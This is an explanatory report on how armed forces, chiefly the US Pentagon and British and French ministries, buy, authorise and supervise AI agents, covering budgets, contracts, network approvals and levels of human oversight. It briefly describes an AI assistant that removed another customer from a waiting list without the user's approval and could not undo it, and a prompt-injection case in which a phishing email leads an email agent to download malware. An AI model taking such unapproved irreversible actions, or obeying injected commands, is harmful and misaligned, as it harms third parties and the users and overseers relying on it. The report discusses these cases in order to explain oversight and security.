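# How Armed Forces Buy, Field and Supervise AI and Autonomous Software Agents

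## How armed forces buy software, and what an AI agent adds

Armed forces depend on software to pay soldiers, count ammunition, plan flights and guide missiles. Military software procurement covers the rules, offices and contracts through which a defence ministry decides what software it needs, finds the money, chooses a supplier and puts the product on its networks. Ministries have recently begun to buy AI agents this way. An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as searches, databases or other programs. Legislatures and ministries designed most of the procurement system for ships, aircraft and vehicles. Agents are difficult to buy through it because they change more often than the budget does, and because somebody has to decide how much they may do on their own. The United States publishes a lot about its military purchases, so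 its system is the easiest to follow in detail.

### Budgets made for hardware

A navy that wants a ship writes a specification, pays a yard to build it, accepts delivery and then maintains it for decades. Software has no single point of delivery, but most military software projects were still bought the way ships are, according to *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from a board of outside advisers to the Pentagon (the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025). Staff spent years writing requirements, took bids, and then worked through the list until it was finished, by which time users often needed something else. The study proposed releasing a first working version within six months and improvements every three months after that. It also noted that a 1987 task force had already given much the same advice.

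Budget rules are part of the obstacle to buying software. Congress funds the Pentagon through separate appropriations, known as "colours of money": one for research, development and testing, one for procurement, and one for operation and maintenance. A truck uses them in order as it is developed, bought and then maintained. According to the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Activities and Proposals* (2025), maintenance money traditionally pays for repairing code and research money for adding a capability, although the two jobs are hard to tell apart. A manager who picks the wrong colour risks breaking the Anti-Deficiency Act, the law against committing money that Congress has not provided.

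Time limits and restrictions on moving money add to the difficulty. Maintenance money normally expires after one year. Managers can move research and procurement money between budget lines without asking Congress first, but only up to $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less. For a $10 million software line, the limit is $2 million. Officials begin work on a budget about two years before the year it covers, and the money can still arrive late. The Congressional Research Service (2026) records two funding lapses and a stopgap law before Congress passed the full 2026 defence appropriation of $839.2 billion. Under a stopgap, departments generally cannot start new programmes.

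In 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to let any of the three appropriations pay for software throughout its life. Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reports that appropriators found "no new or compelling justification" for funding software from a single type of appropriation and told the department to use its existing freedoms first. Their objection has merit, because separate lines let legislators see what they are paying for, and the Pentagon had run pilots of single-budget software without giving Congress enough data to show that they worked better. *Measure and Assess the Effectiveness of Navy and DoD Pilot BA-08 (Software)* (Bianco and Hujber, 2026) studies one such pilot and starts from the Pentagon's complaint that good software practice fits poorly with several appropriations.

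Congress is also divided on this. The annual defence policy act authorises spending but provides no money, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*; the appropriations committees do that. In May 2026 a proposed bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, took up the flexible funding that the appropriators had called premature four months earlier. Because of this split, a reform can win the support of one set of committees and still change nothing in a program office.

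### Who sets the terms of a contract

When armed forces buy software, the contract sets what they may do with it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the American procurement routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* She argues that the route largely determines whether the two sides start from the buyer's terms or the seller's.

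In an ordinary negotiated contract, under Part 15 of the government's general purchasing rulebook, the agency has the most room to bargain over usage rights, data and oversight. Agencies often avoid this route for AI because it is slow. In a commercial purchase, under Part 12, the government buys what the company sells to everyone else. Negotiations start from the company's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy (the list of things customers may not do). Officials can ask for more, but the company has to agree and often wants payment for it.

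An other transaction agreement is not governed by that rulebook. The Pentagon uses it mainly for research and prototypes, and used it in 2025 for its first agreements with four large AI companies. It has almost no default terms, so the side with more bargaining power can decide whether it includes the supplier's restrictions.

An enterprise agreement is one large contract under which many units order a company's products. A unit that places an order a year later mostly inherits the terms negotiated in the original agreement. Similarly, when a supplier adds AI features to office software that an agency already licenses, the supplier's default terms usually stand because the agency would have to reopen the whole deal to change them.

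Tillipman thinks the commercial routes weaken both parties. A company struggles to enforce limits on use, while the government struggles to obtain audit rights, data protection and safeguards against lock-in, where changing supplier would cost too much or take too long. She analyses the rules rather than signed contracts, so her work shows the starting point for bargaining but not the terms agreed in any given deal. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can also impose limits outside the contract by filtering out requests that the contract would allow.

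### Permission to run, and on which network

Even after a contract is signed, a Pentagon system needs an authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network. This is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running the system on that network. The procedure comes from DoD Instruction 8510.01, which the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists among its guidance. Staff rate the harm a breach would do, then choose and install security controls to match. An assessor tests the controls, the official decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and monitoring continues after approval.

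Software approval can take up to two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, which describes a pilot in which AI agents do part of the compliance paperwork. Local variation adds to the delay. The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, from the Pentagon's chief information office, lets each part of the department meet the requirements in its own way, and an approval in one place has not always counted in another. McQuade and colleagues were already calling for mutual recognition of approvals in 2019.

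An AI model that thousands of clerks use on the Pentagon's unclassified network may be missing from its secret network, where it needs a separate installation and approval. The United States grades classified information by the damage its release could do to national security: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. The Pentagon keeps separate networks for these levels: NIPRNet for unclassified traffic, SIPRNet for material up to secret, and JWICS for top secret intelligence. Special access programmes further restrict access to named people. Commercial cloud services have a parallel rating, in which impact levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data and level 6 covers secret data.

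### The parts of an agent

AI agents add the ability to act to software that armed forces already find hard to buy. IEEE's *Agentic AI*, a reference page from the engineers' professional society, distinguishes agents from chat models by their behaviour. A chat model produces text in a single turn, whereas an agent turns the model's output into an action that changes something outside the model, and the result comes back as new input.

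An AI agent has six parts. The model is the trained network, usually a large language model, that reads text and produces the next step. The instructions are standing text that describes the job and its limits. Tools are the programs the model can call, such as a stock database, an email account or a map service. Permissions are the access rights that determine which of those calls succeed. The loop is ordinary code that passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result and repeats until the task ends or a limit stops it. The log records each call and its result.

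An agent's instructions and permissions are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for supervision. A $500 limit on orders written into the instructions works only as long as the model follows it, while a permission that makes the ordering system refuse larger orders works whatever the model produces. Attackers can get a model to disregard its instructions through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text that the agent will read. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners, gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The US National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), warns in its summary of that guidance that excessive privileges increase the damage from a single compromise, and that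 opaque agents make it hard to trace who is accountable.

Official definitions of "agent" often include independence. The Australian guidance describes agents as acting "without requiring human intervention", and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a report for the Pentagon, refers to minimal intervention. IEEE's wording is more useful because it allows for agents with or without human oversight, and the same software can run with a person approving every step or with nobody watching. A unit can tell little from the label "agent" on a contract about which of the two it has bought.

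Announcements often fail to distinguish four kinds of product. A chatbot answers questions, and nothing happens until a person acts on the answer. An office agent files forms, updates records or sends messages, so its mistakes affect administrative systems. An agent that advises commanders may gather reports and propose a plan or a target. It changes no important records, but if a person acts on its mistaken advice, the error can affect the use of force. The software that steers a drone turns sensor data into movement within fractions of a second, usually on the drone itself, and need not contain a language model. Evidence about one of these products is a poor guide to the others, so a commander can't judge how well one will recognize targets in fog from another's record in drafting memos.

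### Three degrees of supervision

Human supervision means being able to approve, watch, correct or stop what a system does, and having the time and information to do so. In the strictest of its three degrees, a person approves each act before it takes effect. In the second, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. In the loosest, the system acts and a person reviews the log afterwards. Military writers often call these "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop", though not all of them use the terms the same way.

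Each degree of supervision has a weakness. Approval takes staff time, and a clerk with hundreds of requests may start approving them without checking. Watching helps only if the person can notice an error and react before it causes harm. Review afterwards suits actions that can be undone, but agents may also take actions that can't. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case, first reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

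A single agent can work under all three degrees at once, with a different one for each tool. The Australian agency recommends roughly this in advice summarised in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. It calls for human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, continuous monitoring and logging for the rest, and more autonomy only as confidence grows. In its own text of July 2026, the agency adds that an organisation may need mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent. All of this is advice from security agencies about known risks, and it does not measure how well any of the three degrees works in a busy headquarters.

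### An invented example: ordering spare parts

Suppose a US Army brigade has too many trucks stuck in the workshop waiting for parts. Its logistics officer wants an agent that reads mechanics' fault notes, checks the stock, looks for an approved substitute when a part runs out, and reorders parts.

The officer makes the first decision about autonomy when writing down the need, because "recommend orders" and "place orders" lead to different systems. The officer should also ask whether the job needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate considers agents suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, and suggests first considering whether to cut the task. A fixed rule can reorder oil filters when stock falls below twenty, without an AI model. The reasons to use an agent are the handwritten notes and the substitutes.

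Next, the brigade's budget staff pay for a yearly subscription from maintenance funds. Six months later, the officer wants the agent to predict breakdowns from engine data as well. That is a new capability, which traditionally requires research funds, and the brigade has none. Budget rules now limit what the agent does, although nobody involved would call this supervision.

The brigade buys through an existing enterprise agreement. Perhaps two years earlier, contract officials elsewhere settled with the supplier which uses it forbids, who keeps the logs and whether customers get notice before the model changes. The brigade can change little of this. If the agreement does not mention logs, any later review depends on what the supplier chooses to hand over.

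The authorising official then assesses the risks and notices that the agent reads emails from outside suppliers, an obvious route for prompt injection. The official accepts the risk on three conditions. The agent gets its own account, so that its actions can be told apart from a clerk's in the log. It can read the stock database but not edit it. The ordering system blocks any order above $500 unless a clerk countersigns.

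Network access also limits what the agent can do. Stock levels are unclassified, but the list of units about to deploy is secret, and the agent is approved only for the unclassified network. It can identify which trucks need brakes but not which of them leave next week, so a human planner must set priorities, however capable the model is. The clerks need access too. The Pentagon now grants it through an automated process, which replaces a decades-old paper form, according to the DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026).

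In daily use, the brigade's supply chief decides which of the agent's orders need approval. Suppose the agent proposes 60 orders a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, so approving them all takes two hours. After a month without errors, the chief lets the 45 cheapest orders go through without approval, holds ten for an hour so that a clerk can cancel them, and requires approval for the five that involve substitutes or large sums. Approval now takes ten minutes a day. But if one in a hundred of the cheap orders is wrong, the brigade places about two wrong orders in a five-day week, and a clerk who checks a tenth of the log will find one roughly once a month.

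Then the supplier replaces the model. The good month was with the old model, so the chief has to choose between trusting the new one and going back to approving every order. Real units will probably face this choice often. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that a January 2026 order from the defence secretary includes a "model parity" requirement, which aims to bring new commercial models into the department within 30 days of their release.

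### What outsiders can see

No outsider could follow a real agent through all these steps, because some of the records are not public. Laws, most policies, large parts of the budget and many contract announcements are public. Other budget items are in classified annexes, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement* on the 2026 budget lists among the documents that define what Congress has funded. Companies also keep some information confidential. OpenAI, for example, has published part of its Pentagon contract, but not the language that would show which provision prevails when the company's filters block a lawful use. An agent's permissions and logs are the best evidence of what it does alone, but they normally stay inside government and company systems.

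The public record is therefore incomplete and uneven in quality. Orders show what leaders wanted and contracts show what the parties agreed, but neither shows whether a unit ever used the software. Auditors see actual practice, but usually some time afterwards and only where they had access. Experiments with officers show how they behave under conditions that a researcher chose. It is safer to examine each kind of evidence separately before combining them, because it is easy to mistake a spending ceiling for money spent, or a rule requiring supervision for evidence that someone had time to supervise.

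## Orders and organisation charts: how the Pentagon was rearranged around software

Since 2018 the Pentagon's leaders have created, merged, moved and renamed the office responsible for AI. Since 2025 they have also rewritten much of the procedure for buying software. They did most of this by signed memoranda, many of which they published. An order or organisation chart is good evidence of who is meant to decide something but weaker evidence of who actually does, because officials can miss a deadline, lack the staff to carry out an order, or leave a post empty.

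### One office, three names

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) began work in 2018 under the Pentagon's chief information officer, who is responsible for its networks. Its job was to spread the use of AI and coordinate the armed services' larger projects. At first it had little power to buy anything and depended on other offices' contracting staff. In the defence policy act for 2021, Congress had the centre report to the deputy defence secretary and let its director make up to $75 million of purchases a year.

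In 2022 the Pentagon created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) by merging JAIC, the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers. The CDAO also took over Advana, the department's main data and analytics platform. One chief, who reported to the deputy secretary, now controlled the AI projects and much of the data they needed. The staff added to JAIC's came mostly from the other merged teams.

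In August 2025, the deputy secretary moved the CDAO down the organisation chart by placing it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describes a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, put the CDAO in his group and abolished three coordinating bodies.

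The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued the same day, 9 January, gave the CDAO the power to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who denies the office data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. AI agents can use only the data they can access, so this power may affect the office's work more than its lower place on the organisation chart does.

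A third memorandum split Advana into three teams and moved some of its staff to financial management within 30 days. One of the new teams runs the War Data Platform, which is supposed to give agents and other software a standard way to reach the department's data.

On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). It has a new logo and web address, but its programmes, solicitations and partnerships continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement mentions no new powers, money or posts. The name follows a presidential order of September 2026 directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term changes no existing AI regulation and marks no technical advance, as Vincent points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger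 after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence.

The office's budget is less clear than its authority. In the January strategy, defence secretary Pete Hegseth names two sources of extra money, the 2025 spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill and an internal reserve, but gives no amount for either.

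### How a software project moves now

Hegseth made his first large change to software buying on 6 March 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), he told every part of the department to treat the software acquisition pathway as the "preferred" route for developing software. He also made two contracting tools the default on that route wherever the law allows: commercial solutions openings, in which companies propose their own answers to a stated problem, and other transaction agreements, the loosely regulated contracts described earlier. He barred all parts of the department from adding their own restrictions unless a statute requires them.

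The pathway dates from 2020, and the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) sets out its steps. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September, puts existing software, open-source code and commercial products ahead of new development. For example, before writing any code, an Army office that needs software to track repairs across several depots must look for something that already exists. It must also examine the repair process, in case the process is the problem.

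If nothing suitable exists, the depots' staff draft a short statement of what they need. A "decision authority", usually the service's acquisition chief or a delegate, records why the project belongs on the pathway and appoints a programme manager. The manager's team then prepares an agreement on how users will take part, an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. The project can't leave the planning phase until these four documents and the statement of need are approved.

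In the execution phase, the team has one year from its first commitment of development money to show that the software is fit for operational use. After that, it must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and users must assess at least as often whether the results are worth the cost. The software still needs an authorisation to operate. The programme office sends data to the Pentagon's acquisition staff twice a year. Under the 2020 instruction, the staff are to use this data to monitor the pathway, not to oversee individual programmes.

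A project on this route does not go through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), in which the Joint Staff examined what each service wanted to buy, and is exempt from the extra rules for major programmes, however much it costs. Both exemptions date from 2020, so the March 2025 order removed few approvals by itself. It mainly pushed more projects onto a route that already required fewer approvals. *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* (Albon, 2025) reports that many specialists saw the order as a first step, with changes to funding, testing and training still to come.

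Many AI agents may never go through these steps. The 2020 instruction describes the pathway as a way to acquire custom software for the department, but a subscription to a commercial agent is usually a finished product. The brigade in the spare-parts example, which ordered its agent under an existing enterprise agreement, would probably produce none of the five documents. The September 2026 instruction also leaves out software developed with research and prototype money until it enters acquisition or operational use.

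### Portfolio executives and the reviews they replace

The reform of 7 November 2025 covered weapons as well as software. Hegseth renamed the Defense Acquisition System the "Warfighting Acquisition System". Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) explains that he built it around portfolio acquisition executives, who each run a group of related programmes. Each executive supervises the contracting officers, answers for the results and puts speed first when making decisions about cost, schedule and performance. The armed services had 30 days to nominate portfolios and 60 days to plan how to move all major buying into them within two years.

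Under a draft of the memorandum obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), "every process, board and review must justify its existence" by showing how it speeds up delivery. GovWin's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* reports the same test in the final version. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published alongside the final memorandum, goes through the reviews one by one. Some of the changes in the table below affect hardware far more than software.

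| Check | What it did | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCIDS | The Joint Staff reviewed the services' requirements | Software pathway exempt since 2020; a new process replaced JCIDS in January 2026 | Department of Defense; DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* |
| Major-programme rules | Added reviews and reports for the most expensive programmes | Software pathway exempt since 2020 | Department of Defense |
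| Analysis of alternatives | Compared options on paper before a programme began | Competing prototypes and trials become the preferred method | Department of War |
| Configuration steering boards | Reviewed changes to requirements | Capability trade councils replace them and can waive technical standards that no law requires | Covington |
| Advisory boards for rapid prototyping and fielding | Reviewed programmes on the "middle tier" route | They meet only when a problem needs management attention | Department of War |
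| Central oversight of testing | Checked test plans and results from outside the services | The services oversee testing for most programmes | Department of War |

Hegseth gave officials 150 days, until early April 2026, to rewrite the department's buying instructions. The log kept by DAU, the Pentagon's training university for buyers, lists a change to the main acquisition instruction on 8 April, about when it was due, but no new version of the software pathway instruction. The steps from 2020 therefore still appear to be the written rule for software.

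The services have since appointed their executives. According to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, the Army chose six, each responsible for requirements, contracting, testing and upkeep in one area. One of the six covers command and control. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the Air Force instead gave all its existing program executive officers the new title on 4 July 2026. It also gave them the power to approve programmes, except some of the largest and most sensitive ones.

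The executives' power over money has grown less than their power over programmes. The 2025 strategy is meant to let them move funds without asking Congress, and Congress wrote the new post into the 2026 defence policy act. But the appropriators had rejected the department's request for flexible software money, and the limits on transfers between budget lines remain.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

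In his six-page AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth tells the department to become an "AI-first" force. The memorandum divides the work into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise (office and administrative work) and names seven "pace-setting projects". Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly to the deputy secretary and Michael.

| Project | Area | Stated purpose |
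|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Have elite units and technology companies find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Improve AI-based simulation and connect it more closely to development and operations |
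| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Make deterrence more active, using "dynamic pressure" with results that staff can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give three million personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write a playbook for building and deploying agents that do office work |

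Some of the descriptions make firmer commitments than others. An outsider could check whether GenAI.mil reaches three million people. The single line on Project Grant does not specify what product, if any, would count as success, though the strategy's classified annex may contain more detail.

Each service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the first seven, and the services had to deliver catalogues of their data in the same period. Hiring plans were due after 60 days and tests of models' "objectivity" after 90. Each of the first seven projects had to give users a demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to include a clause permitting "any lawful use". Hegseth also made the "model parity" requirement, with its 30-day target for new commercial models, a main criterion for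 choosing suppliers.

The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Michael. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and send other problems up for an immediate decision. GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" in a speech that month. His list of possible "blockers" includes authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting rules and limits on data sharing.

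The board cannot waive laws passed by Congress, but much of the Pentagon's detailed procedure for security and testing comes from the department's own instructions. The public strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders know it can drop a test but have no regular way to find out whether it did so for a particular agent.

### Speed and lost checks

Michael, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, defends the strategy by arguing that speed decides who wins in AI and that the department has to keep up with the industry. Companies release new models every few months, so a security approval that takes two years can outlast several of them, and the approved tool may no longer be sold by the time staff receive it.

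*Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, an essay by people who helped shape the November reforms, argues more broadly that weapons take decades to reach the field and that good prototypes rarely become products that troops use. It favours an "85% solution" now over a perfect one years later. It also warns that reviewers may go on demanding the same paperwork, and that appropriators will want more information before they allow money to move freely.

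One Army pilot suggests how fast software work can go once the approvals are in place. Jacob Green's *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (2026) describes how he used AI agents in the pilot to build a prototype searchable collection of about 60,000 pages of procurement law and policy. It took two weekends, with under 20 hours of his own attention and about $1,700 in model fees. A standard cost formula put the same 9,500 lines of code at 6,000 to 7,000 hours of work and at least $840,000, but it estimates effort from the amount of code, which is a doubtful measure when a machine writes it. Green also worked in a development environment that had already passed its security review, so his experience supports approving a shared environment once and reusing it, but offers little evidence about skipping the approval.

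Green also warns that the commercial products Hegseth prefers bring licence fees and limit the government's rights to data. Green thinks the department should buy models and tools, then build most of its applications itself.

The main objection to the reforms is that they make testing less independent. Under the 2025 strategy, portfolio executives directly supervise testing and engineering staff, and technical experts are expected to help reduce the amount of testing. The official who answers for late delivery therefore has authority over the people who might find a reason to delay. Supporters reply, fairly, that the old system divided responsibility among so many offices that nobody was accountable. The Pentagon's director of operational testing still reports independently on the programmes the office oversees, although the September 2026 instruction requires testers to accept validated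 automated results as evidence if they reflect real conditions well enough.

The January strategy favours speed in this dispute. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, so he could mean disagreement between offices or models that do not behave as intended. The memorandum gives no figures for how much delay each review caused or how many faults it caught, so neither side can show whether a particular check was worth keeping.

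The measures he orders also favour speed. The AI office has to track how quickly projects deploy, how long their cycles take, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission effect. The public text includes no measure of error rates or of how well people supervise the software. It applies the same approach to office agents and to Agent Network. The case for speed is much stronger for office agents, because staff can often correct their mistakes, whereas a mistake in Agent Network could contribute to a strike.

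Some members of Congress wanted more formal oversight. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, notes that both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence policy act included frameworks for governing AI, as well as teams to manage and assess models.

### Who runs Maven?

In November 2026 it became harder to tell who holds the authority these orders assign. While updating its website to match its new name, the AI office removed the names of most of its leaders. By 24 November, Vincent reports, the site listed only Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials and their positions.

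Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the office's best-known programme. Palantir built the software, which combines intelligence for commanders, and the department's leaders had ordered that it become a programme of record. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury was no longer director and that several other senior posts were empty. The Pentagon confirmed neither point, so Maven may have had a new director or none.

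Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." A former military official warned that secrecy raises the risk of misuse. Neither cited a case where the missing names had caused harm. A unit that finds a fault in Maven can still report it internally, but a legislator or journalist who wants to know who accepted the fault has no publicly named official to start with.

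The organisation chart Vincent links to dates from February 2025, before the office moved under Michael. A current chart with a full list of names would show only who is supposed to approve a change to Maven. Finding out who actually approved it would require the signed decision or the system's records.

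## How other countries have reorganised for military AI

The Pentagon has a central AI office under its research chief, while the armed services do most of the buying. Britain, France, Israel and China are organised differently. Britain divides responsibility for AI between its head of buying and its head of the armed forces. France created an agency that writes some of its own software. Israel has an AI administration in its defence ministry and several more AI bodies in its army. China broke up the force that ran its military networks, space systems and cyber operations.

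### Britain: two chains of command

In its 2022 AI strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Each part of the ministry pursued the AI it found relevant. A policy unit and the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), a technical team, tried to keep the work consistent.

The UK's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, made greater use of autonomy an immediate priority and called for a "Digital Targeting Web" to link sensors, commanders and weapons. Ministers promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*.

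At the same time, ministers changed who buys equipment. According to *2025 the year in defence*, by the trade association techUK, four people have run British defence since April 2025: the ministry's top civil servant, the chief of the defence staff, the chief of defence nuclear and a new national armaments director, whose group buys and supports equipment. In *The Defence Investment Plan*, the UK Ministry of Defence describes this as simplifying 17 organisations into four areas.

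The armaments director's group, which absorbed the ministry's equipment buyers, research laboratory and digital department, took about a year to form. In October 2025 the minister Luke Pollard told MPs that it was "still being designed" (Parallel Parliament, *National Armaments Director Group*, 2025). The ministry declared it complete the following April (*NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*).

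The group also includes UK Defence Innovation, which ministers launched in July 2025 with a protected budget of £400 million a year, as they told Parliament in *Defence Reform* (2025). It replaces or oversees several older innovation units. RUSI, a London defence think tank, asks in *Same, Same but Different?* whether it is a true central hub. The budget suggests that it is, but the government called it an "umbrella", which left its authority over some of the units unclear. The ministry planned to have it fully operational on 1 July 2026.

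The AI projects named in the investment plan are smaller. The ministry intends to spend £300 million on them over four years: £100 million on a new taskforce, £100 million on Project FRONTIER and related work (mainly decision-support software), £80 million on command software for land forces and £20 million on underwater surveillance. The plan also assigns about £3.6 billion of equipment spending to "AI and autonomy" over the same period, without separating AI software from the machines it controls. All of this spending depends partly on savings of more than £10 billion elsewhere, which techUK's *DefTech and the DIP* identifies as a risk to delivery.

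The UK's new Rapid AI Delivery taskforce (RAID) began in June 2026 and reports to the chief of the defence staff, outside the armaments director's group. It works on planning, intelligence analysis, the electromagnetic environment and drone swarms, in sprints of six to nine months. The government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announces exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls" without listing them. It also promises strict assurance and a new expert advisory group.

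Companies can send ideas to RAID through an online form, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* says this is not a procurement process, so a start-up with a useful tool still needs a contract. Founders and investors told Coulter, a reporter at the technology news site Sifted, that slow procurement could undermine the taskforce. The MP Mike Martin made a similar complaint about how procurement affects small firms in Forces News' *Lack of MOD procurement reform absolutely influenced defence spending, says MP*.

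RAID also needs networks and data that the armaments director's group controls. In August 2026 the ministry named Dan Rodenhurst as its next chief digital and information officer (*NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*). From September he was due to lead more than 3,000 specialists and oversee £5.5 billion for networks and £1.8 billion for the targeting web. The ministry also gave his teams a part in developing RAID. The taskforce and the digital staff answer to different chiefs, and it is unclear from these announcements who would decide if the taskforce wanted to put a model on a secret network and the digital staff considered it unsafe.

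The DAIC has its own conflict, because it is supposed to both speed up the use of AI and test it. The UK Ministry of Defence (2025) expected the centre to open its AI Model Arena, a platform for assessing suppliers' models, by March 2026. Ethical advice comes from a separate panel, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* dates to 2021. Overton wrote *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026) for a campaign group that considers the country's safeguards weak.

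A more independent check may come from the AI Security Institute, a government body outside the ministry that tests advanced models. The institute has no deadline for getting tools to troops, which should make it easier for its testers to report poor results. The ministry has so far committed only to exploring with the institute how to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task", a promise its leaders made in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to all staff.

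According to Britain's investment plan, at least 20,000 people in defence had AI tools in their office systems by mid-2026, but agents were still in trials. Buyers had chosen one or more of six new "commercial pathways" for over 300 purchases. These early figures measure activity. The ministry also wants to shorten the average time it takes to reach a contract, and success there would be better evidence that the reorganisation works. If RAID's first sprints began in June, they should end between December 2026 and March 2027.

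### France: an agency that builds and buys

France's Ministry of the Armed Forces created its AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024. The agency's task is to turn experiments into dependable tools for the forces, according to *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026), an article on the website of the association AASSDN. AMIAD answers to the minister and is not part of the army, navy or air force. Its legal basis is a decree of April 2024, and the ministry's *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) sets out its internal organisation.

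The director of AMIAD, France's defence AI agency, told the National Assembly in January 2025 that his essential task was to make AI a reality for the armed forces and the ministry's staff. In the transcript, Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025), he separates AI for office work, where he treats the ministry like any other business, from AI for decisions that people have time to think through. The Pentagon makes a similar division between enterprise and warfighting projects, but in France one agency is responsible for both.

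The agency has its own engineers. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Ingénieur en IA agentique confirmé senior F/H* is an advertisement for a developer of AI agents to start at the agency in November 2025. It is evidence that the agency intends to build agents, but not that a unit has received one. In March 2025 the ministry also announced €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris, and a programme to develop robots that move in packs.

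AMIAD also buys models. It signed a memorandum with the French company Mistral AI in March 2025, and a three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that all the ministry's forces and departments can use Mistral's models, software and services, as can affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The agreement works much like an American enterprise agreement, with AMIAD overseeing it for everyone. It does not show how many people use the products.

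AMIAD builds some agents itself, which should make it a better customer because its engineers can judge whether a supplier's product is worth the price. But the people who evaluate Mistral's work may also be evaluating their own. A defence ethics committee has advised the French minister since 2020, but it does not test software.

### Israel: one administration and a growing number of army units

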